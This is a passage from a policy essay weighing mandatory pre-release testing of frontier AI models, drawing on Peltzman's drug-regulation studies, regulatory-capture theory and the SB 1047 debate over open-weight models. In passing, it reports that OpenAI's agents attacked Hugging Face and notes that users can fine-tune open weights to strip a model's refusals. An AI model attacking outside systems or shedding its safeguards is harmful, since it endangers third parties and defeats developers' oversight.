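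This could still have been good for patients if the missing 25 drugs were useless. To find out, Peltzman estimated how much buyers gained from new drugs, which is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Buyers gained about $52 million a year from each year's new drugs before the amendments, and about $10 million a year afterwards. Losing $42 million every year for ever is equivalent to losing $420 million at once, at the 10 per cent discount rate he used.

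Peltzman weighed the cost of the 1962 drug amendments against the money they saved by keeping out drugs that didn't work. If salesmen had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped once doctors had some experience with them. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3 per cent of their markets both one year and four years after launch. Peltzman concluded that little money had been wasted on ineffective drugs, and that the amendments cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

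He also checked his result against expert opinion, and one of those checks was less favourable. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. But he calculated that the money wasted was about a third of the drugs' value in both periods. He thought the results would have been much the same if Congress had simply put a quota on new drugs.

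Libertarians took up the study quickly. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) praised Peltzman and his colleagues for facts that nobody could dismiss as "merely ideological". *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a summary by FDA critics, acknowledges that the estimate depends on nothing else having changed in 1962. Drug launches had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, and the FDA's defenders said that researchers were running out of easy discoveries. Peltzman's equation accounts for almost all of this earlier fall, but it has only three explanatory variables and fifteen years of data.

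### Britain and the "drug lag"

Comparing the United States with another country is a useful check, since a shortage of discoveries should have affected both. Peltzman used William Wardell's comparison of drug launches in the United States and Britain. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain, and in 1966–71 only 0.52, a relative fall of 54 per cent. Critics called this the drug lag. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the damage, because British firms also sold in America and would drop a drug if American trials made it too expensive.

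Britain also had a committee on drug safety, set up after thalidomide, to which companies submitted new medicines by voluntary agreement. The comparison is therefore between a strict system and a lighter one, and it favours the lighter one. Development costs also rose in America, from an average of $1.2 million per new drug in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1973, according to *Assessing the impact of field of use restrictions in patent licensing agreements*. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase.

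Peltzman measured the cost of requiring proof that drugs were effective and removing the FDA's deadline. In the earlier years he used for comparison, when about 40 new drugs a year came out, the FDA already tested drugs for safety before release, but it had to meet a deadline. Nobody proposes that a chatbot developer should have to prove that its product works. Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release its model if the National Security Agency takes too long, so it is much closer to the drug law before 1962 than to the law that replaced it.

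Peltzman also left drug safety out of the paper and called his method "inadequate" for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, which are the drugs most like an AI model that could help make a weapon. But he reported that a separate analysis of those drugs made the amendments look worse.

The critics' best reply is the history of American drug approval. After the thalidomide scandal, Congress replaced a six-month safety check with far more demanding requirements, even though that check had largely prevented the disaster in America. The critics expect a modest AI test to become more demanding in the same way.

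### What later reforms changed

Some of the damage was reversible. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees if it met targets for speed. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) cites a 2008 study by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, which found that the 1992 reforms brought large gains to patients and companies with minimal loss of safety. According to the Washington Examiner, the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025. That is at least as many as companies launched annually in the 1950s, though the two counts may not be exactly comparable. The article argues that the number is still too low, because companies now have more than 14,000 experimental drugs in testing each year, up from about 11,000 before the pandemic.

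Generic drugs are a better test of the effects of delay alone, because patients have already used the same medicine for years under its brand name. The law required the FDA to decide on generics within 180 days but set no penalty for missing the deadline, and by 2015 the median wait was 42 months. Mulligan found that approvals rose from 54 a month to 73 after a new commissioner made competition a priority in 2017. A deadline in an AI bill may likewise have little effect unless missing it has consequences.

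Mulligan also estimates that quick approval of the Covid vaccines had enormous net benefits. He adds that people waiting for an approved treatment turn to remedies that the FDA does not regulate, some of them dangerous. Software users could do the same. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro expects people to download foreign open-weight models if Washington delays American ones.

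### Where a model differs from a medicine

Carpenter, who is not a critic of the FDA, doubts that its methods would transfer easily to AI. The first difficulty is deciding what the product is. Every pill of a given drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients. But users can retrain an AI model or build software around it that gives it new abilities. In an earlier essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter points out that if every altered version counts as a new product, the agency will have too many to examine and will miss dangers, but if only the most basic models count, dangerous variants will escape examination.

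Testing before release can also come too late for an AI model, because a thief can steal the weights of a model that its developer never released, whereas a drug that fails its trials and is never sold harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether the agency would have to approve large training runs too, which would be far more intrusive than a test before release.

A bad drug mostly hurts those who take it, while a model that helps someone write a computer virus can hurt people in countries where nobody uses it. Carpenter infers that countries would have to harmonise their rules much more than they do for medicines, since developers could move to wherever the rules were lightest. Harm that crosses borders weakens the case for a national approval regime, but it also weakens the libertarian argument from Peltzman. He found little waste because disappointed buyers stopped buying a drug. The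 victim of a cyberattack never bought the model, so he cannot protect himself by choosing a different one.

Approval also produces evidence, because a company that has to satisfy a regulator tests more than it otherwise would. A company with more products on the way has a reason to behave well. Promises to test later are much less reliable. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Unlike approval, liability can give a developer a reason not to look for dangers.

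Supporters also hope that approval will make buyers more confident. A hospital might be quicker to buy a model that the government has examined, and private testers can't easily sell that reassurance, because people who haven't paid for their findings can use them too. Peltzman looked for this effect in drugs, but found that demand for new drugs fell after the 1962 amendments while their relative price hardly changed. New drugs' first-year share of hospital sales also fell, from 5.6 to 4.9 per cent. The effect might differ for AI, because drug buyers already had a government safety check before 1962 and AI buyers have nothing similar.

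### Risk and uncertainty

The FDA knows roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have spent decades measuring how often liver damage happens and how bad it gets. In Lyons's objection to testing AI, this counts as risk rather than uncertainty. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who used "uncertainty" for cases where the possible outcomes are known but their odds are not. Bronwyn Howell, also of the American Enterprise Institute, raises the same objection to AI rules that borrow risk-management methods.

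Carpenter largely agrees, and he thinks the problem may be deeper than the one Knight described, because nobody can even list all the possible outcomes of AI. Statisticians need such a list before they can assign probabilities, and he estimates that medical researchers took a century or more to draw one up. Testers tend to look for what people have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions, but none of their scenarios included a large enough fall in house prices.

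Not knowing the odds of harm is a good reason not to call a model "proven safe", but a weaker reason not to test it. Testers can check directly whether a model can find a way into a power company's network, even if nobody can say how likely someone is to try. Critics who cannot estimate the danger also cannot know that a test does more harm than good.

### A break-even sum

One can instead ask how much damage a dangerous release would have to do for testing to be worth the delay. Suppose 1 model in 100 is dangerous, a test catches half of the dangerous ones, and the delay costs $100 million per model. Testing 200 models would then catch one dangerous model on average, at a cost of $20 billion, so testing is worthwhile if a dangerous release would do more than $20 billion of damage. In general, the break-even damage is the cost of delay per model divided by the chance that a model is dangerous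 and the test catches it.

The $100 million is roughly what a month's delay would cost a company in sales if it sold $40 billion a year and its new model would raise that by 3 per cent. The loss to the public could be smaller, because some of those sales would go to rivals, or larger, because customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it.

| Assumption | Damage at which testing pays |
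|---|---|
| Starting figures | $20 billion |
| Delay of three months instead of one | $60 billion |
| Delay costs $1 billion a model | $200 billion |
| Only 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous | $200 billion |
| Blocking a model prevents a fifth of the harm, because similar models remain available | $100 billion |
| Test runs alongside the developer's own checks, so delay costs $10 million | $2 billion |

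Critics mostly object to the delay that testing would cause. Out of Control argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do more harm than delaying a cure, because the model would have helped in every part of the economy. The newsletter also notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while many AI models are released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. Castro compares AI to aircraft, whose safety reviews take five to nine years.

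Supporters of testing can answer that drug approval is slow mainly because the trials are. Researchers have to wait for patients to recover or die, whereas a model can answer 600 chemistry questions in an afternoon. But those answers show only what the model can do, not its effects on people, which a drug trial measures.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the test wrongly blocks 1 safe model in 100, and losing such a model costs the public $5 billion. That adds about $50 million to the average cost of testing a model and raises the break-even damage to about $30 billion. If officials are as fearful as the FDA's critics say, false alarms will be more common than that.

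Supporters of testing put more weight on the size of the disaster. In Dean Ball's example of a $5 trillion attack, testing would be worth the money even if only 1 model in 25,000 were dangerous. But nobody can tell whether the real rate is 1 in 25,000 or 1 in a million, and by this reasoning a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any precaution. Carpenter and Ezell reject such reasoning, saying that imagining the destruction of the world should not by itself lead to the most restrictive rule, and that anyone who imagines the worst must also consider how people would respond to it.

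The other disputed number is the share of dangerous models that the test catches. It should count only models whose dangers the developer would otherwise have missed or released anyway. A government test that finds only problems the company already knew about and was going to fix adds nothing to this share, however accurate it is. Cutting the share from a half to a twentieth raises the break-even damage from $20 billion to $200 billion.

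## Does required testing protect the largest companies from competition?

A large company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its smaller rivals more. Some of the largest AI laboratories have asked Congress to make testing compulsory, and critics suspect that this is their motive and call it regulatory capture.

### Why a company might want a regulator

The theory of regulatory capture goes back to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 paper by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase there. Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He wondered why industries ask the government for rules when they could ask for money. His answer was that a subsidy attracts new firms,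 which take a share of it, while a rule that keeps new firms out protects the existing ones.

His evidence came from industries where newcomers needed permission. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its power over new banks to cut the rate at which they opened by 60 per cent. Truckers were applying for more than 5,000 new federal certificates a year, while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

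Stigler's study of truck weight limits is closer to the AI dispute than those examples, none of which was a safety rule, because the public had a good reason to want limits on trucks that damaged the roads. By the early 1930s every state had such limits, and the railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, where more farmers owned trucks, and where the average rail journey was long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. For six-wheel trucks, the link between weight limits and road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance, while the link with the railways' interests was clear.

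A testing law could protect the largest companies if legislators write it around what the leading laboratories already do. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argued on OpenAI's behalf that developers should have to monitor their models for misbehaviour. OpenAI had just introduced such monitoring for its Astra model, and Lehane hoped that OpenAI's framework for reporting incidents would inform federal policy. Such a law would require little new work from OpenAI, while its rivals would have to build the whole system. Most people who know how to monitor a frontier model work for companies that have one, so even an honest legislator would probably start from those companies' practices.

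### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

A test costs about the same whether the developer spent a little or a lot on the model, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's budget even if the same rule applies to everyone.

The nearest published estimate concerns a different bill, California's AB 1018 on automated decisions. According to AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, complying could cost a firm between $2 million and $6 million over ten years. The figure comes from asking four language models and is weak evidence. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable", which is partly why its author tried language models.

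The table compares a firm that spends $50 million on a model with one that spends $5 billion, assuming each releases one model a year. The first two rows use the published estimate, and the others are assumptions.

| Cost of the rule | Share of a $50 million model | Share of a $5 billion model |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 a year (low estimate) | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| $600,000 a year (high estimate) | 1.2% | 0.012% |
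| $5 million for each test | 10% | 0.1% |
| Three months' wait | 24% ($12 million) | 6% ($300 million) |

In the last row, the small firm spends $4 million a month on staff and computers while it waits, and the large firm loses $100 million a month in sales, as in the break-even calculation. Paperwork is a hundred times heavier a burden for the small firm, but delay is only four times heavier, because the large firm has more sales to lose. Delay may still do the small firm more damage than paperwork, since a firm with enough money for a year can run out while it waits.

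A testing cost of 1.2 per cent, the published estimate, would not shut any company out of the market. The argument that required testing protects the largest companies holds only if testing is much more expensive than that, or slow.

Sam Peltzman, who measured the effects of the 1962 drug amendments, later argued that the fixed costs of regulation can favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his view that established drug companies cope with the FDA's requirements far better than small innovators do, and that the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. He thought a rule could be good for health or safety on balance and still reduce competition.

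Supporters of testing reply that the cost of building a frontier model already keeps most firms out. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how an approval regime might work, put the cost of training one at around $100 million and rising. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. A $5 million test would add half a per cent to a $1 billion training cost. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that a requirement to submit a written case that a model is safe would apply only to well-resourced companies, which can afford it.

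The cost of compliance may also fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that legislators could pass a rule now and bring it into force only when AI can do most of the compliance work, which would help startups most. That seems sensible for reports and record-keeping, but it would make little sense for a test of weapons knowledge, because the models that could do the compliance work might be the ones that needed the test.

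### Too few testers

A small developer who can afford a test still has to find someone to run it. Amuse on X, a newsletter by a pseudonymous conservative, compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, each appointment takes nine months, and an engineer whose design fails never learns why. Such a city would get few new bridges, even without banning them.

If required testing has too few assessors, the delays could hurt small developers more than large ones. Suppose three assessors can each examine four models a year, and developers submit 20 a year. After one year, eight models are still waiting, which is eight months' work for all three assessors, and the backlog grows again the next year. A large laboratory can pay an assessor a retainer to keep time free for it, but a lab of 12 engineers probably can't.

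People qualified to test AI models are scarce. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An independent assessor has to hire from the same pool and often needs the laboratories' computers as well. Elon Musk has suggested that leading companies let competitors test their models before release. This would get round the shortage because competitors employ qualified people, but they also have a reason to find fault with a rival's model.

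The effect of a shortage of government testers depends on whether developers can release a model when its test is late. Gottheimer's bill lets a developer go ahead once the deadline has passed, so a shortage would let untested models through. If a developer needed a favourable report before release and no deadline applied, a shortage would delay releases. Libertarians have good reason to care more about this rule than about the price of a test.

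Amuse on X wants Congress to publish waiting times, require assessors to give written reasons for refusals, and let developers take their evidence from one assessor to another. The newsletter credits the FRONTIER Act for requiring a yearly government review of the assessor market, but points out that a report on a shortage comes too late if the obligation has already begun. More assessors would shorten the queue, but would also make it easier for developers to shop around for a lenient one.

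### What the companies have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI models above a certain capability. He also asked senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source projects. A year later OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which was milder than the licensing he had proposed.

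By September 2026 OpenAI wanted binding rules again. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had called in June for a stronger CAISI and a federal framework built on existing state laws. On 9 September Lehane asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before it adjourned, including common testing requirements, independent assessments and incident reporting. He did not ask for licensing. He wanted the rules to cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He also admitted that OpenAI was now backing some California bills it had earlier declined to endorse, and said the reason was the recent jump in capabilities.

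Anthropic's requests have been more consistent. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In March 2026 he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" for chips and models. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, he acknowledged that the motive might be ideological and unrelated to keeping out competitors. In August he warned that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers, would make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

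Sacks objected in September, after Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes his demand that they stop pretending they need an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". This is a fair worry about an agreed slowdown, since competitors who promise each other not to move too fast have less to fear from each other. It applies much less to a testing law, because the government can test each company separately without any agreement among them.

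In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also warns of a "safety cartel". Unlike Sacks, he would rather have public rules like the European Union's if companies cannot be trusted to decide what counts as safe. The EU's rules require evaluations and the reporting of serious incidents.

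The most prominent opponents run enormous companies. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September that AI companies should pause if a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", and he thought new laws unnecessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already have a reason to build safe agents because nobody wants one that disobeys its user, and he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* adds that Zuckerberg also counts on companies' fear of "significant liability". Both arguments are about customers and people who can sue, which leaves out most of the strangers a misused model might hurt.

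Zuckerberg doesn't oppose all government testing. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposed in August that laboratories give the government copies of new models during training, so that officials can find and fix security holes without delaying release. Frazier's *Manifesto Destiny* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, treats this as a more flexible alternative to screening that can take up to a month. Zuckerberg's proposal would remove most of the cost of delay, the part of the burden most likely to put a small firm out of business.

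The simplest version of the capture theory, that large firms want rules small ones cannot afford, does not easily explain Mark Zuckerberg's position. In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, he said that more rules would be "harder for a smaller company getting started", according to Reason. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to Townhall, so it could easily afford testing. If the theory were right, Meta would be asking for such rules too.

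### The pressure from cheap open models

A better version of the theory is based on what each company sells. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to closed models, and cheap open-weight models threaten their prices. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Von Thun thinks the big laboratories "don't have huge moats". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of their calls for a slower pace suspicious, though both she and von Thun believe much of the concern about safety is real.

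OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, The Star, 2026), and investors in a new share offering pay for future profits. The pressure hadn't yet hurt sales much. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025.

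Companies that defend open models have commercial interests too. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open-weight models. Miller (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*, describes it as a plea against broad restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), though OpenAI signed later. Nvidia sells chips to companies that build models and companies that run them, so it gains when there are more of both.

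But a testing law would do little to protect the largest companies from cheap rivals if it covered only the most capable models. If the leading company is four months ahead and has to wait 30 days for a review while its followers release freely, it loses about a quarter of its lead. Amodei made a similar argument in August, after the investor Gavin Baker had criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. An American testing law also could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights abroad. A laboratory worried mainly about Chinese competition would benefit more from limits on China's access to advanced chips, which OpenAI reportedly supports as well.

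### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best measurements of how a technology rule affects small firms come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside suppliers of their tools, such as advertising and visitor counts. In the week after the law took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15 per cent. Sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became about 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of these effects had faded by the end of the year, though they lasted in advertising.

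In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect on phone apps. They estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones.

The app study is weak evidence about a testing law with exemptions, because the privacy law covers almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with one app. It is a good warning against a testing law without exemptions. The website study is more relevant to a law that has them. The sites were choosing suppliers, and a big name may have looked like the safer choice once mistakes could bring a fine. A hospital choosing between a government-tested model and one from an exempt startup might reason the same way, in which case the exemption itself would put the startup at a disadvantage. This effect is only a possibility, since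 Peltzman found no such gain in buyers' confidence after the 1962 drug amendments.

### Whom the exemptions let off

Most proposals spare small developers. California's and New York's laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act's threshold for its highest tier is much higher. A company that can spend only $50 million on a model would usually fall below these thresholds, so its share in the table above would be zero.

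This answers the complaint about startups but raises a difficulty for supporters of testing. OpenAI wants rules that depend on a model's capability and apply only to a few rich laboratories. Those two conditions cover the same companies only while capable models are expensive to build. If a small company matched the frontier cheaply, legislators would have to choose between leaving a dangerous model untested and imposing the cost of testing on the kind of competitor they had promised to protect. Sacks's argument and the argument for testing would both be strongest in that case.

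Exemptions for small firms are more consistent with Stigler's theory than they might seem. He noticed that political decisions often favour small firms, because they have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government set oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, and the largest could import 3.8 per cent.

His theory is weaker at explaining why industries fight new rules. The most famous line in his paper overclaims, according to a retrospective in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition. According to another ProMarket article, from 2021, cases of industries opposing new regulation "seem too numerous to ignore", and the theory is better at explaining what happens once regulation exists. The defeat of SB 1047 and the lobbying that held up Trump's testing order in May 2026 fit the pattern of industry opposition.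 A testing law could therefore burden the large laboratories at first and protect them from competition later, as the agency hires their former staff and Congress forgets to update the thresholds.

Kahn doubts that an advantage for large companies is a reason to have no rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety laws, though he grants that chains probably find those laws easier to follow. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a model and a city has many inspectors.

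Both sides also tend to overstate how much the companies' motives prove. Whether a model can help someone attack a power grid doesn't depend on who profits from testing it, and Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't make Huang wrong about new laws. A company's interest is a reason to check its evidence and read its preferred wording carefully.

### How to recognise capture

A company's attitude to rules that would cost it more than its rivals is some evidence of whether it fears its models or its competitors. Townhall points out that Amodei's September essay asked for outside audits without mentioning product liability, which would weigh most on the companies whose products do the most. It is fair to ask Anthropic about that omission, though one essay is weak evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both support a size threshold, which suggests that they are concerned about their models rather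 than their competitors.

A company's voluntary restrictions on itself are also evidence of why it supports rules, because they don't burden its rivals. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that wanted rules only to hold back its rivals would have had little reason to hold itself back first, though a cynic could say that both companies were protecting their reputations before selling shares.

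The timing of OpenAI's changes of mind fits either explanation, that it wanted protection from competitors or that it was worried about danger. Its support for rules should rise when competitors get closer if it wanted protection, and when models become more dangerous if it was worried about danger. In 2026, competitors got closer and models became more dangerous within a few months of each other.

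If a testing law passes, the evidence will improve. If companies held their revenue just below a threshold, that would show that the rule discourages growth. So would a fall in the number of new developers that did not also occur abroad. Data on waiting times would be the easiest to collect. If small laboratories regularly waited longer than large ones for the same test, the rule would be protecting incumbents from competition, even if its sponsors had not intended that.

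## What would required testing do to open-weight models?

A small company with a closed model can wait its turn for a test and then start selling it, but open-source developers fear rules they could never meet. Legislators often combine testing with other duties, such as monitoring how people use the model or shutting it down in an emergency. Only a company that keeps the model on its own computers can carry out those duties, so they amount to a ban on publishing weights.

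### What a developer can do after publishing the weights

Every request to a closed model goes to computers the developer controls. The developer can refuse the request, record it, notice that one customer has asked 400 questions about the same water company, and close the account. It can also replace the model overnight. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this, because users can run the model on their own computers. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia's July letter in defence of open models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

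Users can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. A hospital might do this to teach the model its own abbreviations. Someone else might train the model on dangerous questions paired with full answers until it stops refusing to answer such questions, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

The table shows which duties each kind of developer can carry out.

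| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand the model to testers before release | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a risk assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Show that the model refuses dangerous requests | Yes | Only until a user removes the refusals |
| Watch for misuse and report it | Yes | Only on the developer's own service |
| Correct a fault after release | Yes | Only in new copies |
| Shut the model down | Yes | No |

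An open-weight developer can comply with a law that requires only a test. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is close to such a law. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it forbids deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer cooperates with a federal testing programme and hands over weights, code and training data on request. Giving the government the weights is a small concession for a company that is about to release them publicly. Handing over training data is a larger one, since many open-weight developers keep theirs secret.

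Gottheimer's bill is harder to judge because its effect depends largely on what the National Security Agency recommends, and MeriTalk reports no exception for open models. An open-weight developer could pay to retrain a model without certain virology papers if the agency recommended it, but could not comply with a recommendation to filter users' requests. OpenAI's proposal to require all frontier developers to monitor their models raises the same problem, and Congress could adopt it only by exempting or forbidding open models.

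### SB 1047 and other people's copies

California's legislature had this argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. According to the law firm Benesch, the bill as introduced covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and required their developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that an early version also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those above the threshold. As techniques improved, that would have included later and cheaper models, many of them open.

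A group of startups objected that a kill switch requirement could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. They were right if the requirement extended to copies on other people's computers.

By June 2024, amendments had narrowed California's SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained that a developer would have to shut down only the copies it controlled, and that the open-source community could "rest easy". The amended bill also added a condition that a model must have cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and the committee noted that nobody was yet known to have built one.

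This answered the complaint about the kill switch, but the bill still made developers responsible for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies with the safeguards removed, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. Before release, a developer had to put in place reasonable safeguards against the model or its derivatives causing "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or, in the case of cyberattacks and crimes committed by the model itself, at least $500 million of damage. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. The drafters limited some other duties to derivatives that the developer controlled, but not these two.

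Suppose a company trained a model with 10^26 operations and published it. A stranger then used 10^24 operations, 1 per cent as much, to remove its refusals, and attacked a power grid with the result. The modified model would still count as a derivative of the company's model, because the stranger used less than 30 per cent of the original computing. If a court found the company's safeguards inadequate, the fine for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour. If the stranger had used more than 30 per cent, he would have become a developer himself, with his own duties.

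Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) made this their main complaint in a letter to Wiener. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that publishes models. The three organisations said that the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and that controlling what people do with an open model would mean invading their privacy. They particularly objected to having to name tests in advance that would give "reasonable assurance" about versions other people had not yet made. They said they supported effective regulation of AI.

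Their analogy captures a developer's lack of control over its model better than it captures the danger. Typing a ransom note doesn't make it more harmful, but the bill concerned models that would enable an attack by someone who could not otherwise have carried it out. The point about tests is still hard to rebut, because a developer can try a few hundred ways of modifying its model and miss one that a determined stranger finds.

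The letter also warned that startups and universities would soon pass the computing threshold. This was less convincing, because the cost threshold also applied, and few universities will spend $100 million on training a single model. *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) argues more convincingly that the bill amounts to "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Open models already on the internet would remain available, but companies would hesitate to publish the next generation.

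Supporters replied that most open models were derivatives of other models or fell below the threshold. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explains that, on this view, someone who builds on Meta's largest Llama model has no duties because Meta is responsible for its safety. This protected the thousands of people who adapt models, but not the company that publishes the original model they depend on.

In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments to SB 1047. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", as in negligence law, instead of giving reasonable assurance. It also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division. *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi's commentary on the late version, describes a nine-member board with a seat for the open-source community. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning was exempt.

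The version of *SB 1047* that the legislature passed limited the shutdown duty to models that developers control, but it still restricted making a covered model or a derivative available to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the final bill as applying to models that developers "directly control", which was true only of the shutdown duty. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Newsom to consider the serious harm the bill might do to open source. "Ban" was too strong a word for the final bill. An open-weight developer would have faced something like a negligence suit, with no earlier cases to show what reasonable care means for someone who has given up control of a model.

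Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, though mainly for a different reason. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also complained that the bill applied only to large and expensive models, and so could give the public a "false sense of security". A law that met this complaint would cover more small, cheap models, and so more open ones.

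California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It imposes no shutdown duty and no duty over derivatives. New York has taken a similar approach, and the federal draft from Obernolte and Trahan closely tracks the state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the draft, developers would review their published plans every year and, with each new model, issue a report covering its intended uses and risk assessments. An open-weight developer can do all of this before it releases the weights.

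### What people get from open weights

Open weights let outsiders check a model without the developer's permission. Researchers studying a closed model see only the answers the company's service returns, and the company can change the model mid-study or close their accounts. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, usually need the weights. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities, says that open source has historically been the more secure way to develop technology.

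Open weights can also make government testing easier. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, it could use weights that anyone could download, so it needed no law or agreement with the company.

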